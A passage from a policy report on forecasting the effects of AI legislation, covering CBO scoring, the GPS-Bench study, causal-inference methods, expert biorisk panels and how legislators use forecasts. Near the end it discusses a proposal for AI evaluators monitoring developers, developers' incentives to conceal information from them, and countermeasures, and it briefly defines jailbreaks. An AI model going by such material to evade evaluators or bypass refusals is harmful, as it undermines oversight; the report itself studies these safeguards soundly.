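A Commonwealth Fund study of three earlier health reforms found that CBO had substantially underestimated the savings from all of them. The study suggests that CBO wants strong evidence that a measure has saved money before, and has difficulty when a law makes several new changes that affect one another. The study compared predicted with actual spending, so some of the gap could have come from the baseline.

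If CBO's caution explains the gap, the same caution would be a serious problem for forecasts of AI bills. A forecaster who required evidence of past success would have to forecast no benefit from a worldwide pause. The SAFE AI Act also combines government evaluators, liability and limits on growth, and the effect of each could depend on the others.

Forecasters can also get the total cost right for the wrong reasons. Suppose they expect 1,000 companies to spend $1 million each on complying with an agent licence, but only 500 comply, at $2 million each. The total is $1 billion in both cases, but half the expected companies are missing and may be running unlicensed agents. Scoring the number of companies separately would reveal the shortfall.

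The Congressional Budget Office points out that it can't determine how accurate most of its cost estimates were, because they are for bills that don't become law.

### Forecasts of AI policies

In *GPS-Bench*, Le, Bui and colleagues (2026) scored AI models' forecasts about AI policies. They collected 1,233 laws, rules and other official documents, including the October 2022 US controls on exporting advanced AI chips to China, and reserved policies from 2024 onwards for testing. A model must predict whether a policy will be adopted, which of 34 kinds of organisation it will affect, and whether each of those will gain or lose.

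In forecasts of whether a policy would be adopted, guessing would score 50%. A model that read only the bill scored 80%, below the 86% scored by knowing only which jurisdiction the bill came from. Adding a record of earlier events raised the model's score to 89%. These scores may be too high, because Le and colleagues found only three failed policies recent enough to rule out leakage from the model's training data. They have recorded 68 predictions about pending policies to check after the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

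The best method without extra training used one model to consider all the organisations together, and scored 0.77 out of 1 at predicting who gains and who loses. Simulating each organisation with a separate AI agent scored only 0.65, and letting the agents talk to one another recovered some of the difference. In another test, training a small model on past policies raised its score from 0.60 to 0.72. This is modest evidence that training on policies with known results would also improve the Predictor.

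The scores don't measure whether a model can predict the size of an effect. A forecast that the chip controls would hurt American chipmakers would count as correct whether they lost $1 billion or $50 billion. Even the direction of an effect is hard to establish from public records, because a chipmaker's sales could rise after the controls and still be lower than they would have been without them. A legislator would mainly want to know how many months the controls delayed Chinese AI, which requires estimating both the size of the effect and how Chinese AI would have progressed without the controls.

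In one set of simulations, the agents formed 77 coalitions, none of which included both American and Chinese members. When Le and colleagues told the agents to reach across that divide, 37 of 72 coalitions included both. A forecast from such a simulation about whether China would join a pause could therefore depend on a sentence in the instructions.

### Measuring a law's effect without an experiment

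Someone has to estimate a policy's effect before anyone can score a forecast of it. Two of the studies in Vivalt's collection, on school phone bans and on rules against buying sugary drinks with food benefits, weren't randomised and used difference-in-differences to estimate effects.

The method compares places that adopt a policy with places that don't. Suppose some American states start licensing AI agents in 2028. Over the next year, serious incidents per million users fall from 50 to 35 in those states and from 48 to 43 in the others. The estimated effect is:

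(35 − 50) − (43 − 48) = −10

The licence seems to have prevented 10 incidents per million users. This estimate is right only if incidents would have fallen by the same amount in both groups of states without the licence. If states passed licensing laws because they had just had an unusually bad year, incidents would probably have fallen faster there anyway, and the estimate would be too high.

When only one state passes a law, researchers can construct a synthetic control, a weighted mixture of other states that matches that state's record before the law. Suppose a mixture of 60% Texas and 40% Florida has tracked California's incident rate closely for years. After California's law, the rate is 40 in Texas, 50 in Florida and 38 in California. The mixture's rate is 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 50 = 44, so the estimated effect of the law is a reduction of 6.

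States often adopt similar laws in different years, which is called staggered adoption. States that haven't acted yet can serve as a comparison for those that have. Using earlier adopters as the comparison is riskier, because the law's effect there may still be growing. Suppose a licensing law prevents 5 incidents per million users in its first year and 10 in its second. State A adopts it in 2028 and state B in 2029. Between 2028 and 2029, the number of incidents prevented per million users rises from 5 to 10 in A and from 0 to 5 in B. Because both changes are the same size, comparing them would suggest that B's law did nothing.

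These methods suit some AI policies much better than others:

| Policy | Possible comparison | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Agent licence | States or industries that don't require one yet | The same companies may sell the same agents everywhere |
| Compute cap | Developers just under the limit, or countries without a cap | There are few large developers, and they may plan their training runs to stay under the limit |
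| National pause | Countries that haven't paused | Research may move to those countries |
| Worldwide pause | The years before the pause | Many other things change over the same years |

State laws on AI already differ, but a developer that improves its safety testing because of California's law will probably release the same model in Texas. Incidents would then fall in both states, so comparing the states would understate the law's effect. A rule requiring a licence to use AI agents in hospitals, for example, would be easier to evaluate because its effects would mostly stay where it applied.

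Comparing countries could overstate the effect of a national pause, because research that moves abroad widens the difference between them. Suppose that an American pause leads to 30 fewer new frontier models in the United States and 20 more elsewhere. The world has 10 fewer models, but comparing the United States with other countries gives a difference of 50.

Even good experiments also give noisy estimates. For the roughly 540 of Astra's forecast effects where Vivalt could calculate it, chance variation in the experiments accounted for about 39% of the squared error. If only a handful of countries tried an AI law, without randomisation, a forecast of its effect could look bad mainly because nobody had measured the effect accurately.

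### From common events to catastrophes

A predictor's good record on small policies is weak evidence that it can forecast catastrophic risk. Suppose 25 states license agents and 25 don't. In each state without licensing, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that local use of an agent causes a catastrophe, and licensing halves that chance. After ten years, the expected number of catastrophes is 0.25 in the unlicensed states and 0.125 in the others. There is a 69% chance that no state has had one, in which case the data can't show that licensing halved the risk. The effect of licensing on the risk of a worldwide catastrophe would be even harder to measure, because the catastrophe would also affect the comparison states.

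The forecasting scores are similarly limited as evidence about rare events and large effects. If a model's 80% ranges contain the right share of results, it can estimate probabilities of around one in ten, but it could still be wrong by a factor of a hundred about something with a probability of one in a thousand. Expecting small effects works well when forecasting nudges, but it may not work for a worldwide pause, which supporters want because they think its effect would be large.

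Experiments usually change one thing for some people while everyone else carries on as before. Allocating chips by lottery within one company would hardly affect its competitors or the price of chips. But if every developer had to use fewer chips, prices could fall, researchers could move to other problems, and governments could start building their own data centres.

Researchers can still test individual steps on the way to a catastrophe. The company Active Site ran a randomised trial of whether access to language models helped novices with laboratory work in molecular biology. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes a survey in which 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts predicted the trial's result and recorded in advance how each possible result would change their forecasts of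 biological risk. Researchers can use the trial to check the predictions about novices, but not to check whether anyone then changed their forecast of the wider risk by the right amount.

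## What expert panels forecast for AI safeguards

Researchers can't run experiments on catastrophes, so they have asked panels of experts to estimate the risk with and without particular safeguards. These forecasts are the closest existing equivalent to what a predictor would give a legislator. One panel considered AI's effect on biological risk, and one of the safeguards it considered was screening orders for synthetic DNA. The first serious bipartisan US bill to require this screening followed in spring 2026, according to Teran's *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026).

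### A panel on AI and epidemics

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute collected the answers between December 2024 and February 2025, according to TIME. Participants then forecast the same outcome under various assumptions. The median expert's answers included:

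| Assumption | Risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists at troubleshooting experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and on DNA orders | 0.4% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes the safeguards. Developers would keep the weights of their frontier models private and protect the models against jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass a model's refusals. Major economies would also require companies that make DNA and similar molecules to screen their customers and orders.

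The fall from 1.25% to 0.4% cuts the risk by about two thirds and removes about nine tenths of the increase that the experts attributed to AI. But the 0.4% forecast applies only if both kinds of safeguard are in place. A legislator voting only on DNA screening can't use it as the forecast for that bill, and passing a law doesn't guarantee that the safeguards it requires will be in place. If a law had a 60% chance of putting both in place and otherwise did nothing, the risk with the law would be 0.74%.

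The medians could also hide the fact that most experts expect little from the safeguards. These three invented experts have the same medians as the real panel:

| | Without safeguards | With safeguards | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0.4% | 0.4% | none |
| Expert B | 1.25% | 1.2% | 0.05 points |
| Expert C | 1.3% | 0.1% | 1.2 points |
| Median | 1.25% | 0.4% | 0.05 points |

The median risk forecast is 0.85 points lower with the safeguards, but the median reduction forecast by individual experts is only 0.05 points. A committee should therefore ask for each participant's pair of forecasts as well as the two medians.

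### Whether the reduction is an effect

Williams and colleagues asked for forecasts conditional on the safeguards, although the word "efficacy" in their title suggests a causal effect. Some experts probably estimated the causal effect anyway, by imagining the same world with the safeguards added. Others may have pictured the kind of world in which major economies all require screening. The fall to 0.4% overstates the effect of screening if governments in that world are also better at catching terrorists, and understates it if they acted because somebody had just attempted an attack.

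The institute told participants to assume the same AI capability with and without the safeguards. This removed one important source of confusion, because participants might otherwise have compared a world of weak AI and strict laws with a world of strong AI and no laws.

The forecasts about capabilities have a similar problem. Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but in April 2025 the nonprofit SecureBio reported that top AI systems already outperformed virologists on the test. Taken literally, the panel's forecast for 2028 was then 1.5%. Yet when the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 77 forecasters some months later, their median for 2028 was still 0.3%, even though the outcome now also included outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage.

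The two groups weren't the same, so this doesn't prove that anyone failed to change their mind. When told to imagine AI passing the test, the first panel may have pictured AI much more useful to amateurs than the systems that actually passed. The institute planned to survey the original experts again, which would help settle this.

### How far the forecasters disagreed

The 77 forecasters who predicted the results of the randomised trial of whether language models help novices in a biology laboratory also estimated the risk of an outbreak in 2028. A quarter of them put it at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more, which is at least 200 times as high. If each outbreak killed 100,000 people, a law that prevented two thirds of them would save an average of about 3 lives a year at the lower figure and about 670 at the higher one. Two legislators who agreed about how well the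 law works could therefore still disagree about whether it is worth the cost.

The trial also gave a rare chance to check a panel's causal forecast. The median forecaster expected access to language models to more than double the share of novices who completed three core tasks, from 12% with only the internet to 27% with both. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, a difference small enough to be chance. Superforecasters came closest, with medians of 8% and 16%. Virologists were furthest away, with 30% and 40%, although there were only 17 of them.

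Learning the trial's results had a modest effect on the forecasts of an outbreak. Of the 65 people who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their forecast, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Asked to suppose that a repeat of the trial in 2026 found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, they gave a median estimate of 0.7%.

The range of forecasts narrowed considerably in the second survey, but by then the participants had seen one another's answers as well as the results. Some of the agreement may therefore have come from participants adjusting their forecasts towards the group's.

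*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that the annual risk rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, and by less with safeguards. This appears to support the first panel's forecast, but the two estimates may not be independent. According to the paper's acknowledgements, Williams and the institute helped to run a forecasting survey, so both estimates may draw on some of the same opinions.

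### Panels on caps, licences and pauses

Other panels have considered AI policy more broadly, but they mostly forecast whether governments will act or how risk depends on AI progress. In 2023, soon after an open letter called for a six-month pause, Metaculus held a two-day workshop for professional forecasters and subject experts. Participants put the chance of restrictions on computing capacity by 2027 at 15%. They also considered the odds of extreme developments, such as AI systems that improve themselves, with and without particular policies. Each question drew only five or six answers on average, and the organisers warned against treating the forecasts as authoritative.

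The largest continuing effort is the institute's panel of computer scientists, economists and other experts, which it surveys monthly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) attributes roughly half of the variation in the forecasts to disagreement between experts. In May and June 2026 the panel estimated the risk of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's forecasts for two scenarios:

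| Catastrophe by | Slow AI progress to 2030 | Rapid AI progress to 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The risk this century under slow progress could depend on why progress is slow. If the technical problems are hard, progress will probably stay slow after 2030. If the cause is a pause, developers could still have the chips and ideas to catch up quickly once it ends. An expert could sensibly give 2% for slow progress in general and 8% for slow progress caused by a pause. The forecasts in this table therefore don't support the claim that a pause would cut the risk from 10% to 2% by turning rapid progress into slow progress.

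The same panel gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. This didn't count as restricting an initial release, because Anthropic had already released both models. The forecast also doesn't cover whether such a restriction would make anyone safer.

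The Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* reports that foreign policy experts also disagreed on almost everything about AI and its governance in 2035, except that governments were unprepared.

### Scoring answers that reality can't settle

Karger, Monrad, Mellers and Tetlock (2021) proposed reciprocal scoring for questions that have no observable answer, such as how many deaths a rejected policy would have prevented. Two groups of skilled forecasters consider the same question separately. Each person tries to predict the other group's median forecast, and loses points according to the distance from it, for example:

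penalty = (my forecast − the other group's median)²

Suppose forecasters are asked how much an agent licence would reduce the risk of a serious accident. A forecaster who thinks the other group is competent and trying to find the truth can best predict that group's answer by making their own best estimate. This gives them a reason to think hard about the licence, even though nobody will ever observe its effect.

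Karger and colleagues first tried the method on questions whose answers they could check, and found it about as accurate as ordinary scoring. They then used it to get superforecasters' estimates of how different pandemic policies would affect deaths from Covid-19. This showed that the method can produce forecasts for policies nobody adopted, but they couldn't check those forecasts because the number of deaths under those policies remained unknown. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) list measures based on other people's forecasts as one way to find skilled forecasters when questions take years to resolve.

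Predicting what a panel will say is a different task from giving a probability, and even experienced people confuse them. The institute asked its AI panel what percentage of members would say in 2030 that progress had been "rapid". The average answer was 23%, which the institute first reported as the chance of rapid progress. A blogger called titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, gives the example of an expert who really does think rapid progress is 23% likely. This expert expects the panel to choose "rapid" 90% of the time if it happens and 20% of the time if it doesn't. The chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is then:

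0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%

The institute corrected its wording but defended the question, because it can score a prediction about the panel but may never be able to score an opinion about how rapid progress was. titotal suggested asking for both. That would also be sensible for forecasts about a law, since a legislator wants to know what the experts themselves believe, and experts have a reason to answer carefully if their predictions about the panel will be scored.

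### When everyone makes the same mistake

Reciprocal scoring works badly when one forecaster knows something the others don't. Suppose an engineer at an AI company has seen evidence that a licence will fail, and puts the chance of a serious accident under it at 60%. The engineer expects the other group, which hasn't seen the evidence, to say 10%. The engineer would therefore expect a penalty of (0.6 − 0.1)² = 0.25 for an honest forecast and no penalty for forecasting 10%, which gives them a reason to withhold what they know.

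This is a realistic worry for AI, because superforecasters keep underestimating its progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters underestimated progress over 18 months more than AI experts did, while the leaders of AI companies were only a little too optimistic. If the institute had scored a company leader on matching superforecasters, the leader would have scored better by making less accurate forecasts.

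Using AI forecasters could make the problem worse. Two copies of one model, given the same question and documents, will usually make similar mistakes, so each can predict the other's answer very well with no knowledge of the law. Models from different companies may also share errors, because their developers train them on much of the same text.

A little arithmetic shows why their agreement is misleading. Suppose that forecasters are typically wrong by 6 percentage points, with no overall tendency to guess high or low. Let r be the correlation between their errors, from 0 if the errors are unrelated to 1 if they are identical. The typical error of the average of n forecasts is:

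6 × √(r + (1 − r) / n)

For 25 forecasters, with invented correlations, this gives:

| | Human experts (r = 0.2) | Copies of one model (r = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Typical spread of their forecasts | 5.4 points | 1.9 points |
| Typical error of their average | 2.9 points | 5.7 points |

The copies appear much more certain, but their average is about twice as far from the truth. Adding another thousand copies would hardly help, because the error they share would remain.

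### What a predictor would add to a panel

A non-agentic predictor could respond much faster than a panel. Williams and colleagues published their report in July 2025, three months after AI had passed a test that most of their participants didn't expect it to pass until after 2030. Ordinary models can already update forecasts more often than a panel can. In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched a dashboard on which several leading models forecast catastrophic risks in close to real time (*Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts*, 2026).

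A predictor could also estimate the separate effects of the safeguards that the biological panel combined. A committee could ask it for the risk with DNA screening alone, with protected models alone, with both and with neither, then ask the same four questions about a law that only the United States adopts.

Developers could also keep a frozen copy of the predictor that made each forecast. Someone could then give that copy the results of a new laboratory trial and check whether its forecast moved to the figure it had given in advance. The institute tried something like this with 77 people, but 12 didn't return for the second survey.

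Training a predictor without rewarding agreement would remove the incentive to repeat the consensus, but the consensus would still be in its training data. No AI-enabled epidemic of this size has happened, so much of what the predictor could learn about preventing one would come from the same experts and the papers they read. LawZero's design would treat the 0.4% as a panel's claim, but there would be almost no outcomes to check it against.

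A legislator might then see the panel and the predictor both give 0.4% and take the agreement as confirmation, even though the predictor had mostly learned the figure from the panel. LawZero could test for this by training two small models on the same data, but removing the panel's forecasts and everything written about them for one of the models. If only the model trained with the panel material gave 0.4%, the legislator should count the panel's and the predictor's forecasts as one.

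## Whether legislators can use such forecasts

A sound forecast is useful only if legislators understand it and let it affect how they vote. In experiments that gave officials evidence about taxes, schools and housing, the officials often changed their minds, and they compared policies better when they saw them side by side. They paid much less attention to how reliable the evidence was.

### How officials respond to evidence

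The best evidence that research can change policy comes from Brazil. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) studied 1,818 mayors who attended a convention in 2016. They invited 881 of them, picked at random, to a 45-minute session that covered how much reminder letters to taxpayers had raised tax payments in earlier trials. About 38% of the invited mayors came. When the researchers telephoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later, 32% of the control group were using reminders. Attending the session had raised that share by about 10 percentage points. Averaged over all the invited mayors, the gain was about 4 points.

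The mayors learned what one policy would do, which is closer to a causal forecast than to an overall risk figure. But the control group got no session. Testing whether the estimated effect itself influenced the mayors would require another group who heard only how much tax went unpaid. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that the session may have worked partly by telling mayors that such letters existed, or by drawing their attention to tax collection. The letters are also cheap and uncontroversial, unlike a compute cap.

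In a separate experiment, 764 Brazilian officials, mostly mayors, estimated the effect of an early-childhood programme and then saw the result of a real trial. On first seeing a result, they moved their estimates an average of about 37% of the way towards it. At that rate, an official who expected an agent licence to cut incidents by 10%, and then saw a study that found 30%, would revise that estimate to about 17%. However, about 28% of officials didn't change their estimates at all and 15% moved theirs away from the result, although rounding in the answers accounts for some of this.

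Legislators choosing between bills also have to notice when one would do more than another, and officials are bad at this when they see policies one at a time. In *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact*, Toma and Bell (2022) asked US federal employees for the most they would pay for each of six hypothetical programmes. The programmes differed in how many people they reached, how long the effects lasted, and whether they affected the final goal or only a step towards it. The sample was 192 people from 22 agencies, according to the Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Understanding and improving how policymakers respond to program impact*.

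If officials' valuations had risen in proportion to impact, the elasticity would have been 1. It was 0.33, so a programme with ten times the impact was worth only about twice as much to them:

10^0.33 ≈ 2.1

Showing officials two similar programmes side by side raised the elasticity of their valuations with respect to impact by 0.26, so that they valued ten times the impact about 3.9 times as much. A calculator that converted the total cost into a yearly cost per person raised the elasticity by 0.20, even though officials could have worked out that figure themselves.

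A forecast for legislators could show policies side by side, with the cost per percentage point of risk reduction under each. Suppose a cap lowers a 10% risk to 6% and costs $40 billion, while a licence lowers it to 9% and costs $5 billion. The forecast would show that each point costs $10 billion with the cap and $5 billion with the licence.

Officials also respond to large effects that rest on weak evidence. *What policymakers want* (Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos, 2026) reports a November 2025 survey in which 1,713 American local officials chose between pairs of hypothetical programmes. Officials were 28 percentage points more likely to recommend a programme with a large effect than one with no effect. Evidence from a randomised experiment instead of a focus group added only 2.2 points, which could be chance. Large effects also made officials think that the evaluation was better.

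Support was also more than 10 points higher when large effects were given as percentage changes rather than percentage-point changes. A sponsor who describes a fall in risk from 10% to 6% as "a 40% cut" may therefore get more support than one who calls it "a four-point cut". These results may not carry over to legislatures, because only 0.7% of the officials contacted took part and only about 43 of the participants held elected office.

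None of these experiments compared a single risk figure with separate forecasts for each option, and none gave legislators forecasts made by AI. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) comes closest to testing AI forecasts on legislators. Its participants play city managers who make a forecast, receive advice labelled as coming from an official AI system, a personal one or a human expert, and then revise their forecast. The experiment measures how much people rely on each adviser, which will matter if legislators check an official predictor against their own chatbots. But it doesn't show which kind of forecast leads to better laws.

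The claim that forecasts for each option are more useful to legislators is untested, but it is plausible because nobody can rank three bills using one number. Evidence from the US central bank, whose staff gave policymakers options labelled A, B and C, also gives it some support. According to *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025), the policymakers disagreed mainly about how the economy works, not about the forecasts. Legislators could similarly all accept a forecast of a 10% risk of disaster but disagree about what a cap would do, and so about whether to adopt it. A causal forecast addresses that disagreement directly, but it may also be the forecast they are least willing to accept.

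Researchers could test the claim in a real legislature. Zelizer (2018), in *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, randomly assigned state legislators to receive research on pending proposals. For an AI bill, researchers could give some legislators a forecast of the overall risk, others forecasts of the risk with and without the bill, and the rest no forecast. They could then see who changed position and who could explain what the bill would achieve.

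### A trigger or a budget office

Under Abaluck's proposal, legislators would not have to interpret each forecast. AI evaluators would have read-only access to every leading developer's code, training runs and research notes. They would continually estimate the chance of particular disasters over the next one, three, six and twelve months if development continued as planned. A high enough estimate would trigger government action, most naturally a pause, followed by a human audit. Development could resume once the forecast risk of resuming had fallen for a fixed period.

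Developers would have a reason to hide things from the evaluators. Abaluck proposes using several evaluator models of different origins, not telling developers which ones, and punishing deliberate concealment. The evaluators would run on secure computers with no outside connection, so that one company's secrets couldn't reach another.

The government would also have to choose a threshold. Abaluck considers a risk of extinction above 10% within a year to be clearly unacceptable, but leaves the right level for later analysis. One suggested rule is to use the highest of several risks, which makes false alarms more common. If each of five forecasts has a 5% chance of wrongly crossing the threshold in a given year, and their errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

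1 − 0.95⁵ = 23%

The trigger doesn't take into account how well a pause would work compared with other policies. Suppose the threshold is 10% and the evaluators put the risk at 12% if development continues. The pause will start whether it would cut the risk to 3% or, because research would move abroad, only to 11%. Stricter safeguards might do more good, but nobody has asked for a forecast of their effects. A pause also doesn't make it safer to resume unless somebody uses the time to improve safety, so the forecast could stay above the threshold indefinitely.

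An automatic pause would also leave nobody responsible for the decision when it took effect. At a June 2026 panel reported by Harvard Kennedy School (2026), former homeland security official Juliette Kayyem argued that predictive tools should inform decisions, but that a person should remain responsible for any consequential action.

In the budget-office model, legislators propose options and the forecaster estimates what each would change compared with current law. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) has roughly 270 employees and completes nearly 700 formal estimates of authorising bills a year, plus thousands of informal ones, according to the National Taxpayers Union's *Strengthening the Congressional Budget Office Will Improve Cost Estimates* (2024). Its analysts often give committee staff preliminary figures while a bill is still changing, as CBO's *An Introduction to the Congressional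 Budget Office* explains. An AI predictor could give legislators similar estimates of how a bill would change risk, including while they are still revising it.

| | Abaluck's trigger | Budget-office model |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Risk if development continues | Risk and cost under each option and under current law |
| Kind of forecast | Conditional | Causal |
| Time covered | Up to a year | Several years |
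| Information needed | Developers' internal records | The text of each option and how people would respond to it |
| Set in advance | A threshold | A baseline and a list of outcomes |

The budget-office forecasts are harder to make, but legislators could use them to see which option achieves more and at what cost. The forecasts must use the same assumptions. If the forecaster assumed fast AI progress for the cap and slow progress for the licence, legislators would learn little about the policies by comparing the forecasts.

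There is some evidence that procedures like this help. *The Democratic Dilemma among Elites* (Dorssom, Zelizer and Kirkland, 2025) found that legislators' beliefs about what proposals would cost were inaccurate and biased, much like the public's. Their beliefs became more accurate when they received expert estimates, and they appeared to rely on accurate beliefs by the time they voted. The paper attributes this to legislative institutions rather than to any special skill among legislators. A predictor built into committee procedure might therefore do more good than a more accurate one whose reports members can ignore.

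A legislature could also combine the two models by requiring a committee to request forecasts for at least three responses, including a pause, within a month of any forecast above the threshold.

### Numbers that look too exact

The economist Charles Manski calls exact policy predictions "incredible certitude" when they rest on assumptions too weak to support them. He commented on a draft of CBO's guide to uncertainty (CBO 2025), but CBO still gives a single amount for each bill. A forecast that a cap will lower the risk from 10% to 6% is open to the same criticism and has much less data behind it.

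One remedy is to state the assumptions so that readers can change them. For a 2023 railway safety bill, CBO expected about 80 hazardous spills a year at an average cost of $230,000 each, or $18.4 million a year. A reader who expects 120 spills can recalculate the cost as $27.6 million.

Another remedy is to give ranges, but readers may not take enough notice of them. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, surveyed 400 people through two development banks. About a fifth were policymakers, and the rest were researchers and aid staff. They paid too little attention to confidence intervals, which show how far chance could have affected a result, and gave more weight to good news than to bad. Together, these biases could leave people with ranges 31% narrower than the evidence justified.

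The respondents handled uncertainty better when they saw how many people a study covered. A forecast of a pause's effects has no sample size, but it could include the number of comparable policies it draws on, which would be zero for a worldwide pause on AI.

Separate ranges for each option can also make a useful law look useless. Suppose the forecaster has two plausible causal models:

| | Without the law | With the law |
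|---|---|---|
| Optimistic model | 8% | 6% |
| Pessimistic model | 20% | 15% |

The law cuts the risk by a quarter in both models, from 8% to 6% in one and from 20% to 15% in the other. If the forecast gives only the ranges, 8–20% without the law and 6–15% with it, a legislator might conclude from the overlap that nobody knows whether the law helps. The forecast should therefore also give the range for the reduction, which is 2 to 5 percentage points.

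Avoiding numbers altogether would be worse. At the Harvard panel, the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock said experts use phrases such as "a distinct possibility" to mean anything from 20% to 80%. A legislator can't tell from such a phrase whether a cap reduces the risk by one percentage point or thirty.

### Who chooses the questions

A forecaster can answer every question honestly and still mislead a legislature if one side chooses the questions. A committee chair who wants a compute cap could ask for a comparison between the cap and no law, and leave out an agent licence that would achieve as much for less money. By law, the Congressional Budget Office serves committees first and helps individual members where practicable. Similar rules for an AI predictor would give committee chairs a lot of control over which forecasts other legislators see.

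If the predictor itself suggested ways of reducing AI risk, officials might never consider one that it omitted. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* examines the risks of officials using chatbots to structure their ideas. The legislature could give opposition members the right to submit their own options, and could publish every option that anyone asked the predictor about.

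Publishing all the requests would also discourage sponsors from searching for a favourable forecast. The National Taxpayers Union reports that lawmakers often request informal estimates from CBO to get a favourable score. With an AI predictor, a sponsor could try a hundred versions of a bill in an afternoon. If all the versions would reduce the risk equally, and each forecast has an independent random error of typically one percentage point, the version with the best forecast will appear about 2.5 points better than it is. A second predictor, trained separately, should therefore make a fresh forecast for the chosen version.

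Human forecasters already struggle to keep up with the number of versions of a bill. *Broken Budgeting* (Sarin, 2026) cites press reports that members of Congress complained in 2023 that slow cost estimates from the Congressional Budget Office were holding up the farm bill. *Kansas Republicans flout fiscal notes* (News From The States) describes an audit that found the state's official cost estimates were often inaccurate, mainly because nobody asked for new ones after legislators amended the bills. An AI predictor could update its forecast after every amendment. But the faster forecasts wouldn't be based on more evidence, and the differences between fifty similar amendments will often be smaller than the predictor's error. It would be more useful to forecast four or five clearly different options, then study the details of the best one.

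The choice of outcome also involves values. Representative Diana DeGette once proposed requiring Medicare and Medicaid, the US public health insurance programmes, to cover help with quitting smoking. Roll Call's *Lawmakers push changes to CBO scoring for preventive health* (2024) reports that CBO told her this would raise costs, but she believed preventing disease would save money in later years. CBO could be right about costs in the period it measured even if DeGette is right that later savings should count.

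A threshold for what counts as a catastrophe can hide most of a law's benefit. Kayyem measures success in disaster management by the harm avoided, for example when 4,000 people die instead of 100,000. If a forecast sets the threshold at more than 1,000 deaths, a law that saves those 96,000 people will appear to achieve nothing. The forecast could instead report expected deaths, costs and delayed benefits separately, so that legislators can decide how much each matters. This would fit the view in *From Prediction to Foresight* (2025) that AI should add to the ethical and social parts of human judgement without replacing them.

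### Legislators who don't want the answer

Some legislators will reject any forecast that counts against their bill. In June 2025, the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the Republicans' budget bill would add $2.4 trillion to the deficit over ten years. According to the newsletter *Checking the Scorekeepers*, many Republicans dismissed the figure because they distrusted the scorers. Critics who distrust an AI predictor could dismiss its forecasts too.

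The Brazilian experiment is mildly encouraging, because officials on average didn't favour results that confirmed what they already believed. But the experiment was about early-childhood education, which is much less partisan than a federal deficit.

A forecast can be useful without persuading everyone. Congress uses Congressional Budget Office estimates to enforce budget rules, so even members who distrust an estimate may have to take it into account. Legislators could also use a predictor to find which assumption would reverse its forecast. For example, if a cap raises the risk only when more than 60% of the affected research moves abroad, an opponent of the cap would have to argue that this much will move, which is a better subject for debate than whether to trust the predictor.

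A small difference between two forecasts could give legislators an excuse to do nothing. Suppose a law costs $10 billion and lowers the risk of a disaster from 10% to 9.7%. This looks trivial, but if the disaster would cost $5 trillion, the expected benefit is:

0.003 × $5 trillion = $15 billion

Based on these figures, the law is worth passing. Legislators could easily miss this, since the local officials in the American experiment were strongly drawn to large effects. A page showing the expected benefit next to the cost would make that mistake less likely. If the law cost $30 billion, the same forecast would be a good reason to vote against it.

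If a forecaster shows no difference between passing the full bill and dropping it only because it can't determine the law's effects, a small trial or a temporary law could be better than either.

### Planning without probabilities

The British government plans for AI partly with scenarios that have no probabilities. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five possible futures. In "Slow Burn", AI progress slows and causes less disruption than expected. In "Take-Off", AI outperforms human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks, and systems that don't act as intended pose severe risks.

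The scenarios update an earlier set. For that set, the office chose two extreme outcomes for each of five uncertainties, such as how capable AI becomes and how far countries cooperate. This gave 32 combinations. Removing the implausible ones left 13, and experts voted for the five they thought most varied and informative. The five new scenarios use six uncertainties and assume no intervention by the British government, so that officials can test a policy against each scenario, much as they might against a budget office's single baseline.

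An official could test a proposed licence for AI agents against different scenarios. In "Open Frontier", where open AI models are widely available, inspectors would struggle to stop people from running unlicensed agents at home. In "Augmented Growth", international standards already keep most systems secure, so a licence might add little. The official could then add rules for downloadable models before the vote, without estimating how likely each scenario is.

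Deciding whether the licence is worth its cost does require some sense of the probabilities. Suppose it costs £2 billion, and would prevent £20 billion of harm in Take-Off and £1 billion in each of the other scenarios. If p is the chance of Take-Off, the benefit exceeds the cost when:

20p + 1 × (1 − p) > 2, so p > 5.3%

The legislator needs to know only whether Take-Off is more likely than about one in twenty, which is easier to determine than its exact probability. A predictor could help, but somebody would first have to redraw the scenarios so that they don't overlap, as this calculation requires. The Government Office for Science expects the real future to mix elements of several scenarios or to move from one to another.

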